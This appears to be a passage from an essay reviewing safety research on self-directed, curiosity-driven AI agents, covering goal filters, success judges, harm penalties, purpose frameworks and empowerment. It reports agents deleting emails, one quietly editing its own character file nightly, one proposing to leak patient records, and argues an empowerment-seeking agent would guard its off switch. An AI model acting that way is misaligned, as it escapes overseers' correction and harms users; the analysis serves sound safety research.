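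A filter can check each goal before the agent attempts it. OMNI's filter for boring tasks would be too weak for dangerous ones, because it multiplies a rejected task's weight by 0.001 rather than 0. If the burner and the drawer were the only goals, with equal weights before filtering, and the filter rejected only the burner, the arm would still try the burner about 500 times in 500,000 episodes.

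An agent that relabels its experience in hindsight can still train on a goal whose sampling weight the filter has set to 0. If the arm knocks the burner on while reaching for the mug, the algorithm can store this as a success at lighting the burner and train on it. The filter therefore has to cover relabelled goals as well. It also has to consider goals together, because "put the cloth on the stove" and "turn the knob" may each look harmless but could together start a fire.

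The judge of success determines which behaviour training reinforces. A designer can require the drawer to be open and every glass intact, so that opening the drawer but smashing a glass counts as failure. This discourages harmful methods, but the arm may have to break a few glasses before it learns to avoid them. Judges also make mistakes. ChatGPT accepted 9% of failures as successes in LMA3's kitchen, and there is no reason to expect a judge of that quality to detect broken glasses more reliably.

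Limiting the environment protects most firmly against immediate harm, since a robot arm can't start a gas fire in a kitchen without gas. Cloos and colleagues cut their agents off from the Internet, the simulator's code and the other runs. But a closed environment doesn't determine what an agent learns inside it, and the designers may not know everything the environment allows, as the mid-jump throw showed.

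Finally, a designer can put content into the drive, for example by subtracting an estimate of harm:

score(g) = absolute progress(g) − λ × expected harm(g),

where λ sets how much harm counts against progress. With λ = 1 and an expected harm of 0.30, the burner in the first row of the table scores −0.10 and the drawer 0.20, so the drawer wins easily. After the child lock goes on, though, the burner's progress is 0.50 and its score rises to 0.20, level with the drawer. A penalty can always lose to a big enough gain in progress, and it is only as good as the estimate of harm.

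People can also just tell a language-model agent what to do. Cloos and colleagues write that instructions, rewards or benchmarks normally define in advance what counts as success for an artificial agent. They wanted to know whether an agent without them would become inactive, optimise one task forever or find varied things to do. They also describe the island as an "unintended role" for a coding assistant, which people normally use by giving it instructions. After 30 hours of choosing their own activities, the agents still worked on the four tasks that the researchers set them. This is some evidence that self-direction doesn't displace instruction following, but the researchers didn't test it by interrupting an agent's unfinished project.

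### Control against creativity

An obvious answer to all this is to tighten every control. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why that has a cost. They write about open-ended search, meaning algorithms that keep producing new things without aiming at one result, and they separate three levels at which its aims can diverge:

- the ideal objective, which is what the experimenter hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt;
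- the explicit incentives, which are what the algorithm actually favours;
- the agent incentives, which are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

In ordinary machine learning, designers usually reward the result they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the reward is more like a guess about what will lead to good results. MAGELLAN's designers, for instance, rewarded no particular skill and relied on a preference for learning progress to produce many skills. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives but doesn't choose the products.

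Their main example is evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who also care about justice and art. They think nearly everything of moral worth came from people going beyond evolution's incentives, so a method that prevented all such divergence would have prevented nearly all of it. I find the example less reassuring than they do, because we judge evolution's results by values that evolution helped give us. Agents shaped by another process could diverge just as far from its incentives and end up with values we would hate.

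The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations and propose experiments instead. One is to run a search for a while, copy it, and continue the copies with different random seeds to see how far they diverge. The thirteen island runs are close to this experiment, except that they diverged from the start.

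Another proposal is a benchmark for "selective discovery", in which an agent must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying a harmful one, such as driving into a wall. This is difficult because the agent has to recognise harm in something it has never done. A designer could train a predictor of harm the way MAGELLAN trains a predictor of success. But MAGELLAN's predictions were least accurate for unfamiliar goals at the edge of the agent's ability, where predicting harm would matter most.

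### Safety certificates that expire

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, go further and argue that people should address these risks before deploying such systems widely. They call a system open-ended if an observer who keeps watching it gets better at predicting what it produces, but an observer who stops learning will always find some of its later products harder to predict.

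It follows that safety can't be a one-time certificate. An observer at time t might accept a product A if

expected harm of A, given what the observer knows at t ≤ ε,

where ε is the most harm anyone is willing to tolerate. Products that pass this test don't guarantee that later ones will. If an inspector approves the kitchen arm after watching a thousand attempts at mugs and drawers, the approval doesn't cover the burner that the arm becomes able to reach next month.

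How far this applies to autotelic agents depends on the agent. Sheth and colleagues focus mainly on systems with no fixed objective, and they note that a fixed reward makes ordinary reinforcement learning easier to predict. An agent with a fixed drive falls between these two cases. Goal GAN's ant doesn't meet their definition, because once it can reach every point in its maze it has nothing new to produce. Language-model agents with growing memories come closer to meeting it.

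Two incidents they cite involve OpenClaw, an agent program that people have connected to their own accounts. In one, an agent deleted emails after it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first. It carried out a task wrongly rather than inventing a goal. In the other, which is more relevant here, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to the file describing its character, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. A drive stored in a text file stays fixed only as long as the agent can't write to that file.

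Sheth and colleagues also claim that safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always worsens the third. Their evidence is that OpenClaw's collection of add-on skills grew past 5,400 within about two months, while an audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that one project grew faster than its security, but not that the trade-off always holds. Their practical suggestions, which don't depend on the claim, include lightweight monitors that pass suspicious cases to more capable ones, limits on how much each new product may differ from the last, and safety tests that continue after deployment.

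Sheth and colleagues answer three objections to their position. Some researchers expect groups of open-ended agents to develop cooperation by themselves, but Sheth and colleagues reply that cooperation in a controlled test may not last outside it. Others value open-ended methods for finding weaknesses in AI systems, which Sheth and colleagues accept as a real benefit that doesn't remove the risks. The last objection is that constraints will either fail or stifle the creativity that makes these systems useful. They reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad restrictions, which is reasonable but leaves open whether effective constraints exist.

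Van Lier and colleagues start from a similar doubt. They argue that full alignment with human values is impossible because people disagree about which values to choose and who should choose them, values change, and nobody knows how to encode them completely. These reasons make perfect alignment look hopeless in practice, but they don't quite prove the paper's further claim that it is impossible in theory. They propose aiming for acceptable misalignment, where the remaining risk is limited, justified and open to reassessment. They compare this to a playground, whose builders can't stop children falling but can keep the falls short and the ground soft. For the kitchen arm, this would mean weak motors and no gas, whatever its drive.

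### Giving the robot a purpose

Two of the same researchers, Richard Duro and Vieri Giuliano Santucci, had earlier worked on a more direct way to influence the content of a robot's goals. *A Formalisation of the Purpose Framework* (Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues, 2024) defines a human purpose as what people want a robot to learn, do or not do, regardless of where it works. For example, the goal "apples in this pot, pears on that plate" fulfils the purpose "sort fruit into containers" in one kitchen.

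The robot needs its own representation of the purpose. This is called a need if a designer builds it in and a mission if the robot acquires it from people. Curiosity can be a need, so the scheme covers the drive of an autotelic agent. Alignment then means that the person's goal and the robot's goal correspond to the same states of the world, even though the person and the robot perceive the world differently.

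In the formal version, a purpose is a set of outcomes that matter to someone:

purpose = {e : u(e) ≠ 0},

where e describes an outcome, such as the number of apples in a basket, and u(e) is its value to the person. Outcomes to avoid have negative values. In a hypothetical scenario, a user wants a robot to visit people by day and to recharge at night, and sets a penalty of 10 for visiting anyone at night. If the robot does both on one night, it gets −10 for the visit and +1 for recharging, or −9 in total.

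Adding values up like this has the same weakness as the harm penalty, because another purpose worth more than 10 would make the night visit worthwhile. Baldassarre and colleagues also describe a strict ranking, in which the robot must fully satisfy its safety needs before anything else counts. This prevents such trade-offs, but it could leave a robot doing nothing if no action is perfectly safe.

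In *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025) tested part of the idea on a simulated arm with three coloured cubes and two boxes. A user gave the arm a purpose, such as learning to manipulate blue objects, and a language model picked out the relevant cube. The arm then started practising near that cube. Its reward gave equal weight to novelty, coming within 15 centimetres of the cube and lifting it at least 5 centimetres.

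The experimenters compared this arm with two others that explored without a purpose. It was significantly better at reaching, pushing and placing the relevant cube, and it was the only one to make any progress in picking that cube up and putting it in a box. It was somewhat worse with the other cube. Most conditions had only three training runs, but the result is plausible because the arm received direct rewards for handling the relevant cube.

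So a purpose can make an agent's free practice more useful to someone. The experiment doesn't show that a purpose can keep an agent away from anything, because no object was off limits.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, let people state purposes less precisely. A language model generates questions for the user until the user confirms that its interpretation is correct. A second model breaks the purpose into weighted missions, and a third writes a drive for each mission. The drive is a formula that equals zero only when the mission is complete and grows as the robot gets further from completing it. For example, if the mission is to put a cylinder at the centre of a table, the drive could be the cylinder's distance from the centre.

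They tested the method with 45 vague requests for three tasks, such as stacking cylinders by size, and report that it produced valid missions and behaviour in simulation and on a physical robot. Because these tasks had definite end states, the experiments tested whether the robot understood a request more than how it used its freedom to invent goals. A purpose that describes the result more exactly leaves less room for such goals.

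### Whether a drive for competence favours influence

A more general worry is that some drives favour influence over the world whatever else the agent learns. This is clearest for empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later senses:

empowerment(s) = the maximum, over ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′).

Here s is the current situation, A is the agent's next action or series of actions, S′ is what it senses afterwards, and I is the amount of information A carries about S′. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can bring about and tell apart. An arm that can produce eight different results has 3 bits of empowerment. If a drawer is locked and only four results remain, it has 2 bits. If the arm is switched off, only one result remains and it has 0 bits.

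An agent that maximised empowerment over a long enough period, and understood its off switch, would therefore have a reason to keep people away from the switch. Keys, money and allies would also raise its score by giving it more options. A powerful optimiser with even a slightly wrong objective may have an incentive to take extreme measures, according to a broader argument that Ecoffet and colleagues trace to Nick Bostrom and Steve Omohundro. Bostrom's paper-clip maker, for instance, might take over the planet's resources.

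The argument applies less directly to learning progress. More tools and fewer interruptions would give an agent more skills to improve, so a far-sighted agent pursuing progress would have some reason to seek both. But it would make no further progress on control it had already perfected. It could also make plenty of progress on trivial skills without influencing anyone, so the attraction to trivial skills that OMNI was designed to fix makes this drive somewhat safer.

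The argument also assumes an agent that plans ahead and tries to satisfy its drive. Most older autotelic agents don't, since their policies never train on the drive. Designers usually calculate empowerment only a limited number of steps ahead, and it counts only what the agent can sense, so an arm that senses only mugs gains no empowerment from money. The argument fits a language-model agent better, since it can plan and has already learned what off switches do.

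The evidence from autotelic agents is thin. Empowerment was linked to success in Crafter, but this concerned control over a game world, not over other people. On the island, agent 9 was excited to find that throwing the rock made new cubes, which it noted "fundamentally changes what is buildable". An agent that sought control would value this discovery, but so would one that was curious or liked building towers. The island had no other inhabitants to influence, and no run included an off switch.

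Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shadow Self* that risky actions were common across 21 language-model agents in scenarios with no malicious input. In their leading example, an agent that summarises patient records for a busy hospital proposes sending them to an external service to save time. The harm here comes from how the agent pursues a goal it was assigned. We can only infer that an agent could choose equally bad means to a goal it invented.

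In a direct test, experimenters would give an island agent a lever that ends the agent's session early and a companion who sometimes pulls it. They could then compare how often agents block the lever when their files describe them as fond of control and when their files describe them as fond of tidiness.
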